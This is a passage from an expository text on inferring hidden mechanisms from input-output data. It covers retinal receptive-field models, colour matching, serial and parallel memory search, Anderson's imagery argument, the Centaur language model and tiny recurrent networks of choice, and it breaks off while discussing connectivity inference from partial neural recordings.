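This suggests that x has three times the weight of y. A cell that computes (3x + y)/4 and replaces negative results with zero would fire this way. So would a cell that computes 2x + y, which gives 3, 1, −1 or −3, and whose N converts 3 into certain firing, 1 into firing half the time, and the negative values into silence. The average cannot be used to tell these cells apart because the four stimuli are the corners of a square and are not radially symmetric. Many experimenters use two-valued flicker because it gives higher contrast. Chichilnisky warns that the average is not in general proportional to the filter with such stimuli, although it is for cells that respond linearly or only cut off negative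 values.

The matching cell fires to (1, 1) and (−1, −1) equally often, so the average of the stimuli it fires to is (0, 0). A cell that fired at random would have the same average, even though the stimulus completely determines when the matching cell fires.

*Spike-triggered covariance* finds the matching cell by looking at how the stimuli before spikes spread around their average. For n spikes, it is the table of numbers

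C = Σ (s − a)(s − a)ᵀ / (n − 1),

where the sum runs over the stimuli that preceded a spike. The entries give the variance of each stimulus value and the covariance of each pair. The analyst searches for directions in which the variance before spikes differs from the variance of the whole stimulus set. These directions are the eigenvectors of C, and the variances along them are its eigenvalues. For the matching cell, with each direction scaled to unit length, they are:

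| | Variance along x + y | Variance along x − y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All stimuli | 1 | 1 |
| Stimuli before spikes | 2 | 0 |

Before a spike, the sum x + y is always far from zero, whether positive or negative, and the difference is always zero. If the cell fired at random, both variances would stay at 1.

It is still unclear whether a large sum excites the cell or a difference suppresses it. With these stimuli, (x + y)² + (x − y)² always equals 4, so the sum is large exactly when the difference is zero. Gaussian stimuli would separate the two, and the covariance method is guaranteed to work only with Gaussian stimuli. In *Spike-triggered neural characterization*, Schwartz, Pillow and colleagues simulated a cell with two suppressive filters and showed it two-valued noise. The analysis returned four suppressive filters, including two that the cell did not have.

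*Complex cells* in the visual cortex resemble the matching cell. They respond equally to a pattern and to its photographic negative, so their spike-triggered average is close to blank. Schwartz and colleagues simulated an idealised complex cell that adds the squares of two filters' outputs. Each stimulus was a set of 48 numbers. The covariance method identified two directions from 50,000 stimuli and 4,298 spikes, and these directions spanned the same plane as the two filters.

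The main drawback is the amount of data required. The error in a filter is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of spikes per stimulus dimension, and experiments in the primary visual cortex typically needed at least 100 spikes per dimension. At that rate, the display with 11,520 numbers would require more than a million spikes, or about 32 hours of recording from a cell that fires ten times a second. Experimenters therefore have to use smaller or coarser stimuli.

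### Wiener and Volterra kernels

The linear-nonlinear-Poisson model assumes a particular sequence of stages. A more general approach, the *Volterra series*, writes the response as a polynomial in the recent stimulus:

r(t) = k₀ + Σ k₁(τ) s(t − τ) + ΣΣ k₂(τ₁, τ₂) s(t − τ₁) s(t − τ₂) + …

The functions k₁, k₂ and so on are *kernels*. The first-order kernel k₁ gives the separate effect of the stimulus at each delay τ, the second-order kernel k₂ gives the joint effect of each pair of moments, and higher-order kernels give the joint effects of larger groups. Wiener rearranged the series so that its terms are uncorrelated when the input is white noise, so an experimenter can estimate them one at a time.

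For the two small cells, the series is short and exact. The brightness cell's firing probability is (3 + 3x + y + xy)/8, and the matching cell's is (1 + xy)/2. The brightness cell's first-order weights, 3/8 and 1/8, are in the same ratio as the components of its spike-triggered average. The textbook *Theoretical Neuroscience* (2000) derives the general rule that, for white noise, the first-order kernel is the spike-triggered average multiplied by the mean firing rate and divided by the variance of the stimulus. The matching cell's average is blank because its series has no first-order term.

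Marmarelis (1972) used kernels to study the catfish retina. He found Wiener's formulation impractical and instead estimated the kernels by cross-correlation, which multiplies the output by earlier values of the input and averages the products. The method works only if the system stays the same throughout the experiment and a few kernels are enough to describe it. A few kernels are often not enough for a neuron with a sharp threshold, because a polynomial needs many terms to approximate a sudden bend. The number of coefficients also grows very quickly. For a stimulus of 11,520 numbers, the second-order kernel alone has about 66 million. The linear-nonlinear-Poisson model keeps the number of coefficients down by allowing only a few filters, while leaving the shape of the nonlinearity N almost free.

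The Volterra approach also relies on *fading memory*, which means that two inputs produce similar outputs now if they have been similar recently, however much they differed long ago. Burghi, Schoukens and Sepulchre (2020), in *System identification of biophysical neuronal models*, point out that a neuron lacks this property when the input is an injected current and the output is the cell's voltage. The voltage opens and closes ion channels, and the currents through them change the voltage, so the cell can oscillate by itself. The channel currents do have fading memory when the voltage is the input, so Burghi and colleagues model them separately, using the voltage clamp, a technique that holds the voltage at chosen values.

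### How well the models predict the retina

Chichilnisky tested the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model on ganglion cells in isolated retinas. He fitted the filter and nonlinearity N for a macaque cell to one sequence of flicker. Then he played a different 20-second sequence 25 times and compared the model's prediction of the cell's spike counts on a given repeat with the average of the cell's responses on earlier repeats. For the tenth repeat, the root-mean-square error was 0.384 spikes per 15-millisecond bin for the model and 0.382 for the average of the previous nine repeats.

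The model predicted a second macaque cell less well, with an error of 0.499 against 0.465 for many repeats. The gap looks small because the cell's random variation accounts for most of both errors. The squares of independent errors add, so the model's rate must have been off by √(0.499² − 0.465²) ≈ 0.18 spikes per bin, or about 12 spikes a second. Across 25 cells from three macaque retinas and 12 from one salamander retina, the model generally came close to the accuracy of repeated trials.

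Ordinary scenes are a harder test for models than white noise, which contains few of their edges and large shapes. In *Nonlinear Spatial Integration Underlies the Diversity of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*, Karamanlis and Gollisch (2021) flashed natural photographs for 200 milliseconds each at several hundred mouse ganglion cells. Models with a single filter predicted the responses of some cells much better than those of others.

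A single filter can fail to predict how a cell responds to fine stripes. Suppose a bright stripe and a dark stripe fall on neighbouring parts of a receptive field and swap places every half second. A single filter that weights both parts equally adds +1 and −1 and gets zero each time, so the model cell never responds. Some real ganglion cells, however, fire at every swap. *Applying Super-Resolution and Tomography Concepts to Identify Receptive Field Subunits* describes such a test, with stripes as narrow as 7.5 micrometres. The standard explanation is that the receptive field consists of *subunits*, each of which passes on increases in its signal but not decreases. The two subunits then contribute 1 + 0 before the swap and 0 + 1 after it, so the cell responds both times.

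In *The Standard Model of the Retina* (Meister, 2025), the subunits are bipolar cells, which carry signals from photoreceptors to ganglion cells. The ganglion cell's response is

G = Σ wᵢ N(Bᵢ),

where Bᵢ is the filtered light signal in bipolar cell i and wᵢ is the strength of its connection. According to Meister, this model, with different parameters, accounts for a wide range of behaviour across about 40 types of ganglion cell. He recalls that three reviewers of a paper on a new visual phenomenon each showed independently how the model would explain it, including some of the quantitative details. (They had already seen the results, so this was a weaker test than a prediction made in advance.)

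Modeling responses to moving natural scenes may require more than these two layers. The review *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) calls deep neural networks the most successful models of these responses so far, but notes that their flexibility makes them harder to interpret. In *Interpreting the retinal neural code for natural scenes*, Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues (2023) tried to achieve both accuracy and interpretability by fitting a three-layer network to ganglion cells' responses to these scenes. The network's accuracy came close to the experimental limit, which depends on how much a cell's response varies when the same film is repeated.

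They then compared units inside the network with separate recordings of interneurons, the retinal cells between photoreceptors and ganglion cells. They had not used these recordings in the fitting, yet the interneurons' activity correlated highly with that of units in the network. The network also reproduced many effects that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli, such as the burst of firing when one flash is missing from a regular series. *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes* credits the dissection of such a network with explaining how this and other effects could arise from simpler steps.

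The match between hidden units and interneurons is much stronger evidence about mechanism than accurate prediction of the ganglion cells, because nothing in the fitting forced the hidden units to behave like real cells. But the match confirms only that similar signals exist in the retina, not that each interneuron affects the ganglion cell as strongly as the matching unit affects the network's output. The network's explanations of how interneurons combine to produce particular effects are therefore hypotheses. Testing them requires changing an interneuron's activity and checking whether the ganglion cell's firing changes as predicted.

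### What a fitted filter stands for

A filter fitted to a ganglion cell's spikes summarises the effects of everything between the screen and the electrode. The stages of a successful model therefore can't be assumed to match parts of the retina, with the filter as the wiring and N as the spike generator. Even the bipolar filters in Meister's model combine the effects of several cell types. The ring around the centre of a bipolar cell's receptive field comes from the lateral networks of horizontal and amacrine cells, and feedback from amacrine cells helps to make the bipolar cell's response brief. A change in a filter could originate in any of these cells.

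A further ambiguity in models with several filters is that different sets of filters can generate the same responses, as with equivalent linear systems. Schwartz and colleagues simulated a cell that adds the outputs of two filters after setting negative values to zero and squaring the rest. The spike-triggered average was a blend of the two filters, and the covariance method returned another filter at right angles to that blend. Neither was one of the cell's actual filters, but together they span the same space as the true pair and can generate the same responses, as can infinitely many other pairs. When the simulated cell had four filters tuned to stripes of different orientations, the average was a round spot with a ring, which did not reveal the orientations.

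The random (Poisson) spike generator can also mislead because it can fire again immediately after a spike, while a real neuron briefly cannot. The covariance method may then produce suppressive filters that look like an effect of the stimulus but come from the cell's own spiking. Pillow, Paninski and colleagues (2005) modelled primate ganglion cells differently in *Prediction and Decoding of Retinal Ganglion Cell Responses*. Their model filters the stimulus, lets a leaky store of charge build up until it triggers a spike, and adds a current after each spike. It accurately reproduced the cells' responses, including their precise timing. Two models with different internal steps can thus both predict ganglion cell responses well, at least where the timing of individual spikes does not matter.

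The estimated filter can also change with the stimuli, partly because the retina adapts to the prevailing brightness and contrast. There is also a statistical reason. In a simulation by Schwartz and colleagues, a cell with a fixed filter produced one average when the noise consisted of isolated flashes and a different one when the values were evenly spread over a range. Both were wrong, and more data would not have corrected them. A model also cannot show how a cell responds to features missing from the stimuli, so an experiment in black and white reveals nothing about its response to colour.

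Finally, a stage in a model may correspond to only part of a cell. The starburst amacrine cell helps the retina detect the direction of motion. Its branches seem to perform separate motion computations, so Meister suggests treating each branch as a subunit. He also notes that a model with enough rectified subunits can in principle approximate any function of the stimulus. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the subunits are bipolar cells. Identifying them as bipolar cells depends on anatomical evidence, including the known connections from bipolar to ganglion cells.

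### Recovering a circuit from its responses

Anatomical knowledge can also go into the fitting itself. Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021), in *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits*, asked when responses alone would determine the connections of a small network whose units stand for individual neurons. In their theoretical model, the inputs reach the output both directly and through a layer of hidden units, which pass on positive signals and block negative ones. They proved that an experimenter who can apply any input and read the output can recover the connections under three conditions:

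- every hidden unit has a connection to both the input and the output;
- no two hidden units have input weights in the same proportions;
- no input weight to a hidden unit is negative.

The condition on signs matters because of a simple identity:

max(0, x) = x + max(0, −x).

The left side describes a hidden unit that x excites. The right side describes a direct connection from x together with a hidden unit that x inhibits. The two circuits always give the same output. But if the experimenter knows that the connections to the hidden units are excitatory, only the left-hand circuit is possible. In the retina, for example, biologists know that bipolar cells excite their targets.

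Under these conditions, two ambiguities remain. The hidden units can be numbered in any order, and a unit's input weights can be larger if its output weights are smaller to match. Linear systems leave much more ambiguity because their units have no thresholds. With thresholds, each hidden unit switches on at a particular boundary among the possible inputs, and its weights can be inferred from the position of that boundary.

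The theorem assumes perfect data and allows negative inputs, which cannot occur if the inputs come from neurons that block negative signals. Bagherian and colleagues therefore also ran simulations with limited data. They built circuits with 36 or 96 connections, recorded their responses to images and trained a second network to imitate them, with a penalty that favoured few connections. When the second network had about 500 possible connections of known sign, it recovered most of the true circuit, but recovery failed completely when the signs were not given.

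They then applied the method to four types of ganglion cell in the mouse retina, where the known anatomy left only a few hundred connections to determine. For one type, the fitted circuit matched the accepted structure but had an additional component. For the other three, the method produced circuits that nobody had yet confirmed. These circuits depend on assumptions about which neurons can connect and which signals flow forward, but they are specific enough for an experimenter to look for the predicted connections in the tissue.

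## Inferring mental processes from behaviour

Psychologists who study perception, memory or choice usually cannot examine tissue to find the parts their theories predict. They rely mostly on people's answers and response times. Such evidence was enough to establish one fact about the eye roughly a century before anyone could measure it.

### Three numbers for every colour

In a colour-matching experiment, an observer looks at a disc with a test light of a single wavelength in one half and a mixture of three fixed lights, called primaries, in the other. The observer adjusts the intensities of the primaries until the two halves look the same. *Formulae for generating standard and individual human cone spectral sensitivities* uses as its example the measurements of Stiles and Burch, who chose primaries of 444, 526 and 645 nanometres (blue, green and red). Any three lights will do, as long as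 no mixture of two matches the third.

For some test lights, the experimenter has to shine one primary onto the test half instead, which counts as a negative amount of that primary. If negative amounts are allowed, people with normal colour vision can match every test light using three primaries, but not two.

In the 19th century, Thomas Young and Hermann von Helmholtz explained colour vision by three kinds of receptor. The argument from matching starts from the assumption that a receptor reports only one number, the total light it absorbs. If a light has energy E(λ) at wavelength λ, and one kind of receptor has sensitivity l(λ), its response is

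L = Σ l(λ) E(λ).

A dim light at the wavelength to which a receptor is most sensitive and a bright light at another wavelength can produce the same response L, so the response does not determine the wavelength. Two lights look identical if they produce the same response in every kind of receptor. With three kinds, a match must satisfy three equations, and the observer can adjust the intensities of three primaries, so a solution exists for every test light. Two primaries would be enough for an observer with two kinds of receptor, but three would usually fail for an observer with four.

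Physiologists first measured the light absorbed by single human cones in the 1960s and found three kinds of cone. Earlier colour-matching experiments had shown only that three independent signals reach the brain. An eye with four kinds of receptor would make the same matches if its nerve fibres carried only three combinations of the receptors' responses. The human eye does have a fourth kind of receptor, the rod, which contributes mainly in dim light.

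The matches also did not determine the receptors' sensitivities. If one eye's receptors respond with L, M and S, a second eye whose receptors respond with L + M, M and S would accept exactly the same matches, although one of its receptors has a different sensitivity curve. This is because two lights that produce the same L, M and S also produce the same L + M, and two lights that produce the same L + M and the same M must produce the same L. In general, as *Deriving the cone fundamentals* explains, matching data determine the three curves only up to a 3 × 3 linear transformation. Kalman found the same freedom in the state variables of a linear system.

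Colour matches made by dichromats, the rare people with only two working kinds of cone, can remove most of this ambiguity. A dichromat can match any light with two primaries. Protanopes lack the L cones, so their matches give two unknown mixtures of the M and S curves. Tritanopes lack the S cones, so their matches give two unknown mixtures of L and M. M is the only curve that can be built from both pairs, apart from its overall height. Comparing other types of dichromat gives L and S in the same way. The method assumes that dichromats have lost one kind of cone and that their other two are normal.

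The L, M and S cones are most sensitive at about 559, 530 and 426 nanometres, the values used in *Little information loss with red-green color deficient vision in natural environments*. Experimenters could not have found these values from the matches of people with normal vision alone, however many they collected. The dichromats helped because they have, in effect, the same visual system with one cone type missing.

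### Searching memory for a digit

Reaction times seem to show mental steps more directly, because a process with more steps should take longer. In *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, Sternberg (1966) used them to study how people check whether an item is among those they have just memorised.

In his first experiment, eight students each saw a series of one to six different digits, one at a time, for 1.2 seconds each. Two seconds after the last digit, the student got a warning signal and then saw a test digit. The student pulled one lever if the test digit had been in the series and another if it had not. Students pulled the wrong lever on only 1.3% of trials, so the interesting measurement was how long they took to respond.

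The average time rose by 37.9 milliseconds for each extra digit in memory. A straight line with this slope and an intercept of 397 milliseconds accounted for 99.4% of the variance in the average times. In a second experiment, six students kept the same set of one, two or four digits for a long run of trials. The slope was almost the same, at 38.3 milliseconds per digit, even though the students had used each set about 120 times on average.

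Sternberg inferred that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one after another, in a *serial* search, at about 26 comparisons a second. He attributed the 397 milliseconds to everything else, such as perceiving the test digit and moving the hand.

He also inferred that the search continues to the end of the list even after it finds a match. A search through s digits that stopped at the match would need (s + 1)/2 comparisons on average when the answer is "yes", and s when it is "no", so the line for "yes" answers would be half as steep as the line for "no" answers. The two lines had nearly the same slope, apart from unusually fast "yes" answers to a series of one digit in the first experiment. Sternberg suggested that scanning the whole list might be quicker despite the extra comparisons, because checking for a match might be slow and might interrupt the scan, and a full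 scan would need only one check at the end.

The alternative is a *parallel* search, which compares the test digit with all the memorised digits at once. Sternberg knew that a parallel search could also slow down with more digits. If comparison times vary at random and the answer must wait for the slowest, more comparisons make a very slow one more likely. But if the comparisons are independent and adding digits does not change their speed, the average response time can rise only so fast. The observed rise exceeded this limit, so he rejected parallel searches of that kind.

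### Two searches with identical times

Parallel search could also work differently from the rejected kind. Memory might divide a fixed capacity for making comparisons equally among the digits it has not finished comparing, so that adding digits slows every comparison. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, recounts that soon after Sternberg's paper, he and others showed that limited-capacity parallel models can produce the same straight lines as serial ones.

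The equivalence is exact when the random times are exponentially distributed. An event with rate v then has probability v·dt of happening in the next tiny interval dt, however long one has already waited, and the average wait is 1/v.

In the serial search, comparisons run one at a time, and each takes an independent, exponentially distributed time with rate v. The total time to compare n digits is the sum of these times, which averages n/v.

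In the parallel search, all n comparisons start together and each runs at rate v/n, so the first finishes at rate n × v/n = v. The remaining n − 1 comparisons then run at rate v/(n − 1) each. The time already spent on an exponential wait doesn't affect the time remaining, so the next comparison also finishes at rate v. The same holds at every later stage, so the total time is again the sum of n independent exponential times of rate v.

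With an average of 38 milliseconds for a single comparison, the models predict these average search times:

| Digits in memory | Serial | Parallel, independent comparisons | Parallel, shared capacity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 38 ms |
| 2 | 76 ms | 57 ms | 76 ms |
| 4 | 152 ms | 79 ms | 152 ms |
| 6 | 228 ms | 93 ms | 228 ms |

The independent parallel search could produce a rise of 190 milliseconds between one digit and six if its comparisons were slower, averaging 131 milliseconds. But the second digit would then add about 65 milliseconds and the sixth only 22, so the line would curve. Sternberg tested for this and found that his data differed significantly from such a curve.

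No such test can distinguish the serial search from the parallel search that divides its capacity among the digits. Both produce the same distribution of times, including the same average and spread. If the serial search checks the digits in random order, the order in which the comparisons finish also has the same probabilities in both.

The straight line therefore shows that extra digits use up a limited capacity, not that the search is serial. A flat line would have been more informative, because a serial search could produce one only by speeding up each comparison in exact proportion to the number of digits. That is hard to believe, so flat lines are usually good evidence for parallel processing.

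Townsend complained in 1990 that many psychologists still read rising lines as proof of a serial search. Some defended this reading as simpler or as a harmless convention. He replied that when researchers describe processing "as if serial" by convention, they soon accept as fact that it is serial. He also doubted that the serial account is always simpler. When practice makes a rising line nearly flat, it may be simpler to suppose that a parallel search has gained capacity than that a serial search has become parallel.

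### Experiments that can separate them

Separating the two searches requires a different experiment. Townsend reviewed several, including these three.

| Experiment | Serial search | Parallel search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Make each of two items harder to process, separately and together | The two delays add up | The joint delay is less than the sum |
| Show only targets, and vary how many there are | The number makes no difference | More targets give faster answers |
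| Cut processing short, then ask for a second guess about each item | At most one item is half processed | Several items may be half processed |

For the first experiment, suppose that each of two comparisons takes 40 milliseconds, or 60 if the experimenter blurs the item. A serial search takes 80 milliseconds with no blurring, 100 with one item blurred and 120 with both. A parallel search that ends when both comparisons are finished takes 40, 60 and 60, because the two delays happen at the same time. This reasoning assumes *selective influence*, meaning that blurring one item affects only the processing of that item.

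A parallel search with shared capacity violates this assumption. When one comparison finishes, its capacity passes to the other, so blurring the first item also delays the second. Similarly, a worker with a 40-minute job and a 60-minute job will finish both after 100 minutes, whether doing them in turn or switching between them. The delays therefore add up, as in a serial search. The exponential version of the model also gives the serial result in the second experiment, since the first comparison finishes at rate v however many targets there are. These two experiments can rule out many parallel searches, but not the shared-capacity search that caused the original difficulty.

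The third experiment has a better chance of distinguishing parallel from serial search if the items have several features. A person who is dividing capacity among three letters when time runs out may have seen part of each, and should make better-than-chance second guesses about several. A strictly serial search would leave at most one letter partly seen. Townsend and a colleague tried this in a pilot experiment, and the data fit the most lenient serial hypothesis but did not fit the stricter ones well. The method still cannot distinguish a parallel search from one that switches rapidly between items and leaves each partly processed.

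Results from these methods vary with the task. In Townsend's review, experiments with several targets on display mostly favoured parallel processing. In pattern-matching experiments, people seemed to process complex patterns serially and simple ones perhaps in parallel. According to Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory*, Sternberg reviewed fifty years of evidence in 2016 and still judged a serial search of the whole list to be the best explanation of results from the original memory task.

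It is difficult to tell whether a search is serial or parallel, partly because this question is not easily separated from others. In *Experimental Discrimination of the World's Simplest and Most Antipodal Models*, Townsend, Yang and Burns (2011) list three: when the search stops, whether the comparisons affect one another, and how much extra items slow the search. Sternberg's straight line bears mainly on the last, and it is evidence for a serial search only under an assumption about the others.

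### Pictures, descriptions and Anderson's argument

In the 1970s, psychologists disagreed about what people have in their heads when they imagine an object. One side held that it is something like a picture, with parts laid out in space. The other held that it is a set of *propositions*, abstract statements such as "the knight attacks the king", stored in the same format as the meaning of sentences. Anderson (1978) argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behaviour could never settle the matter.

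He started from the premise that a representation yields predictions only when combined with the processes that use it. In a model of a mental task, an encoding step E turns a stimulus into a representation, a transformation T changes that representation, and a decoding step D turns the result into a response. The response to a stimulus S is D(T(E(S))).

Now take any other format into which one can translate every representation without losing a distinction, and let f be the translation and f⁻¹ its reverse. A rival model can use the new format with the steps

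E* = f·E, T* = f·T·f⁻¹, D* = D·f⁻¹,

where the step on the right always comes first. Running the three steps in order gives

D*·T*·E* = D·f⁻¹·f·T·f⁻¹·f·E = D·T·E,

because each f⁻¹ undoes the f next to it. The rival gives the same response to every stimulus. It also passes through a matching series of internal states, so if each of its steps takes as long as the original step, the reaction times are the same too.

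Anderson illustrated this with an experiment by Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard, in which people saw a tilted letter and decided whether it was normal or a mirror image. In a picture model, the letter is a grid of filled and empty squares. The model rotates the grid in small steps until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid. This explains why people take longer the further the letter is from upright.

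Anderson's propositional model represents the letter R as a list of statements about its strokes, their lengths, the angles between them and the angle of the whole letter. The model changes this last angle in small steps. It takes the same number of steps as the picture model and gives the same answers.

Both models need the extra assumption that the change is gradual, since a program could change the angle from 120° to 0°, or rotate a grid by 120°, in a single step. Anderson considered this assumption no more arbitrary in the propositional model than in the grid model. The example also shows that the propositional process need not be as clumsy as the formula f·T·f⁻¹ suggests, because it does not have to draw the letter, turn it and describe it again at every step.

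Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, replied that Anderson's theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. One of the fallacies he listed was the assumption that an invertible function relates the corresponding states of rival theories. This assumption fails if, for example, people store the thickness of a letter's strokes under one theory but discard it under the other. A question about thickness could then tell the theories apart. Anderson had stated the condition, but he thought that pictures and propositions could meet it because a long enough list of propositions can describe everything in a picture.

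Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model is as credible as an image model just because it can account for the data behind image models. Anderson had anticipated a similar complaint, that one theory predicts a result while the other is merely adjusted to fit it. He answered that the successful prediction came from a representation and a process together, so it was not evidence for the representation alone.

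Anderson's theorem seems right about unrestricted processes, but real processes have limits. The rival model has to be as fast as the original, and if it had to translate back and forth at every step, it might need to work faster than neurons can. Anderson conceded that knowledge of the physiology could rule out such a model, though he thought too little was known at the time. He also acknowledged that simplicity and efficiency might help to show whether people have one code for both words and images or a separate code for each. He concluded that, "barring decisive physiological data", behaviour could not establish whether the representation is pictorial or propositional.

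### Centaur and the prediction of human choices

Sternberg and Anderson studied models of one task at a time. Binz, Akata, Bethge and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, tried to cover a large part of experimental psychology with a single model called Centaur.

Binz and colleagues started with Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter language model that Meta had trained on ordinary text. They wrote out the records of 160 psychology experiments in plain English, including what each participant saw and chose on every trial. These records cover more than 60,000 people and more than 10 million choices, in tasks such as gambling, memory and learning from rewards. The researchers kept the original model's weights fixed and trained a small set of added weights to predict the human choices in the transcripts.

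The researchers tested Centaur on participants whose data they had left out of the training. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur also predicted choices well in tasks with a changed cover story or structure, and in a domain missing from the training data.

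A preprint of the work had called Centaur "a foundation model of human cognition", and critics attacked this claim more than the scores. In *Centaur: A Model without a Theory*, Bowers, Puebla, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested it on tasks where human limits are well known. People can usually repeat about seven digits after hearing them once, but Centaur could reproduce as many as 256. It could also report a reaction time of one millisecond, which is impossible for a human. A model that had acquired anything like human short-term memory should fail on long lists without examples of failure, even if, as a defender could say, these tests lie outside the range of the training data.

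Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?*, tested whether Centaur uses the instructions for a task. They removed the instructions from the transcripts or replaced them with an instruction to always give one particular answer. A person who understood the new instruction would follow it. On some tasks, however, Centaur still predicted the original participants' choices better than the specialised psychological models did. This suggests that part of its success comes from statistical patterns in the sequences of choices.

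When people tend to repeat their choices, a program can exploit this by predicting that they will repeat their last one. Centaur could do this in its main test, because it saw a participant's real choices up to each trial before predicting the next. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Centaur has to act as the participant, the behaviour it generates differs systematically from human behaviour, despite its accurate predictions.

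Centaur may still be valuable as a benchmark. If it predicts choices much better than a psychologist's model, the psychologist has missed some regularity in the choices. Binz and colleagues used it this way to find a better model of how people choose between products with several ratings. The explanation was this simpler model, which people could read.

### Networks with one to four units

Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, instead used very small *recurrent* networks, with only one to four units. A recurrent network feeds the activity of its units back into them at the next step, so it can carry information from one trial to another. Each network received an individual's last choice and its outcome, and gave the probability of each possible next choice.

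Tiny neural networks fitted to the behaviour of humans and animals in six well-known reward-learning tasks often predicted choices better than the standard psychological models and about as well as much larger networks. The larger networks' extra units added little, which suggests that a few variables are enough to summarise the information a subject carries from one trial to the next in these tasks.

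With so few variables, one can plot everything that the network does. Suppose that an animal chooses between a left and a right lever, and let x be its current preference for the left. A standard learning model changes x after each trial by

change in x = α(r − x),

where r is 1 after a reward on the left, −1 after a reward on the right and 0 after no reward, and α is the learning rate. If α is 0.3 and x is 0.5, a reward on the left raises x by 0.15. A graph of the change against x is a straight line for each outcome, with a slope of −0.3.

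A fitted network can produce curves instead of straight lines. A curve would mean that the learning rate depends on the animal's current preference, which the standard model does not allow. Ji-An and colleagues found several departures of this general kind. For example, the tendency to repeat choices varied with the subject's current state. A psychologist can read such an effect from the graph, write it as an equation and test it on new data. Nobody can do this with Centaur's 70 billion parameters, but Centaur covers 160 experiments, while each tiny network covers only one subject in one task.

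Even a network with one readable variable leaves the mechanism open. Applying the learning rule again and again, starting from x = 0, gives

x = α[r₁ + (1 − α)r₂ + (1 − α)²r₃ + …],

where r₁ is the latest outcome, r₂ the one before it, and so on. One animal might keep a running value of x and update it after every trial. Another might remember the separate outcomes and work out this weighted sum whenever it has to choose. Both would make the same choices with the same probabilities, and a network with one unit would fit both equally well. As with Moore's smallest machine, the network shows how little an animal needs to carry forward, not how much it actually stores. An experimenter who could erase the memory of a single past trial would change the second animal's preference but would find nothing to erase in the first.

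## Inferring circuits when most neurons are unrecorded

Besides observing behaviour, neuroscientists can record many neurons at once with electrodes or a microscope. *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics* (Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2024) puts the largest simultaneous recordings at tens of thousands of neurons, which is still a tiny fraction of most cortical circuits. These recordings show when each recorded neuron was active, but not which neurons synapse onto which. Tracing synapses directly is difficult and expensive, so researchers have long tried to infer the connections from the activity.

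### Three meanings of "connected"

A small circuit that controls the crab's stomach shows why the word should be used carefully. It produces the *pyloric rhythm*, a repeating cycle in which a group of pacemaker neurons fires first, then a neuron called LP, then a group called PY. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* recounts how physiologists established the connections by recording from inside the neurons and removing some of them from the circuit.

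*Anatomical connectivity* is the set of physical synapses. According to *The Effects of Temperature on the Stability of a Neuronal Oscillator*, the pacemaker neurons inhibit both the LP and PY neurons, but only LP signals back to them.

*Functional connectivity* is any statistical relationship between the activity of two neurons. The PY and pacemaker neurons have strong functional connectivity because they fire in strict alternation. An observer can predict the next pacemaker burst from the last PY burst, even though no synapse runs from PY to the pacemaker.

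*Effective connectivity* is the influence that one neuron has on another. Researchers usually estimate it by fitting a model of how the neurons' activity arises. For example, PY may influence the pacemaker indirectly, because PY inhibits LP and LP inhibits the pacemaker. The most direct test is to silence PY and see whether the pacemaker's timing changes.

### From correlations to fitted couplings

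The simplest method measures the correlation between every pair of neurons and infers a connection wherever the correlation exceeds a threshold. *Small-worldness favours network inference* notes that researchers use this method widely, although it looks like an oversimplification. If neuron C excites A and B, which have no synapse between them, all three pairs are correlated, so the method may infer three connections when only two exist.

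*Partial correlation* deals with this case by asking how far A and B still vary together once C is taken into account. If r(AB) is the ordinary correlation between A and B, the partial correlation is

r(AB | C) = [r(AB) − r(AC) r(BC)] / √[(1 − r(AC)²)(1 − r(BC)²)].

If A and B each have a correlation of 0.8 with C and no other link, their correlation with each other is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The numerator of their partial correlation given C is then 0.64 − 0.64 = 0. Neuroscientists call this *explaining away* a correlation.

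Fitted coupling models try to explain away correlations across a whole population at once. *Ising Models for Inferring Network Structure From Spike Data* (2011) describes the general idea, which is to adjust the connections of a simple model network until its spikes resemble the recorded ones as closely as possible. In an Ising model, each neuron is either on or off at any moment, and each pair has a coupling that makes the two more or less likely to be on together. A *generalized linear model* (GLM) also uses the order of events. A common version is

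rate of neuron i = exp(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ hⱼ),

where bᵢ sets the neuron's baseline, hⱼ summarises the recent spikes of neuron j, and wᵢⱼ is the coupling from j to i. This is the linear-nonlinear-Poisson model of the retina with other neurons' spikes as the stimulus. A positive wᵢⱼ suggests that j excites i, and a negative one suggests that it inhibits i.

The method can work very well under ideal conditions. In *Reconstruction of recurrent synaptic connectivity of thousands of neurons*, a GLM recovered the wiring of a simulated network of 1,000 neurons, misclassifying less than 1% of the connections. No recording of a mammal's cortex comes close to those conditions.

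### A signal nobody recorded

Let the activity of two neurons be

A = h + a, B = h + b,

where h is a signal that both receive, and a and b are private noise. The three are independent, and each has a variance of 1. Neither neuron affects the other. A and B each have a variance of 2, and they share a covariance of 1 through h, so their correlation is ½ = 0.5.

Each neuron's correlation with h is 1/√2, so the numerator of the partial correlation is 0.5 − (1/√2)(1/√2) = 0, and the apparent connection disappears. The experimenter cannot make this correction without recording h. A longer recording would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.5 correlation.

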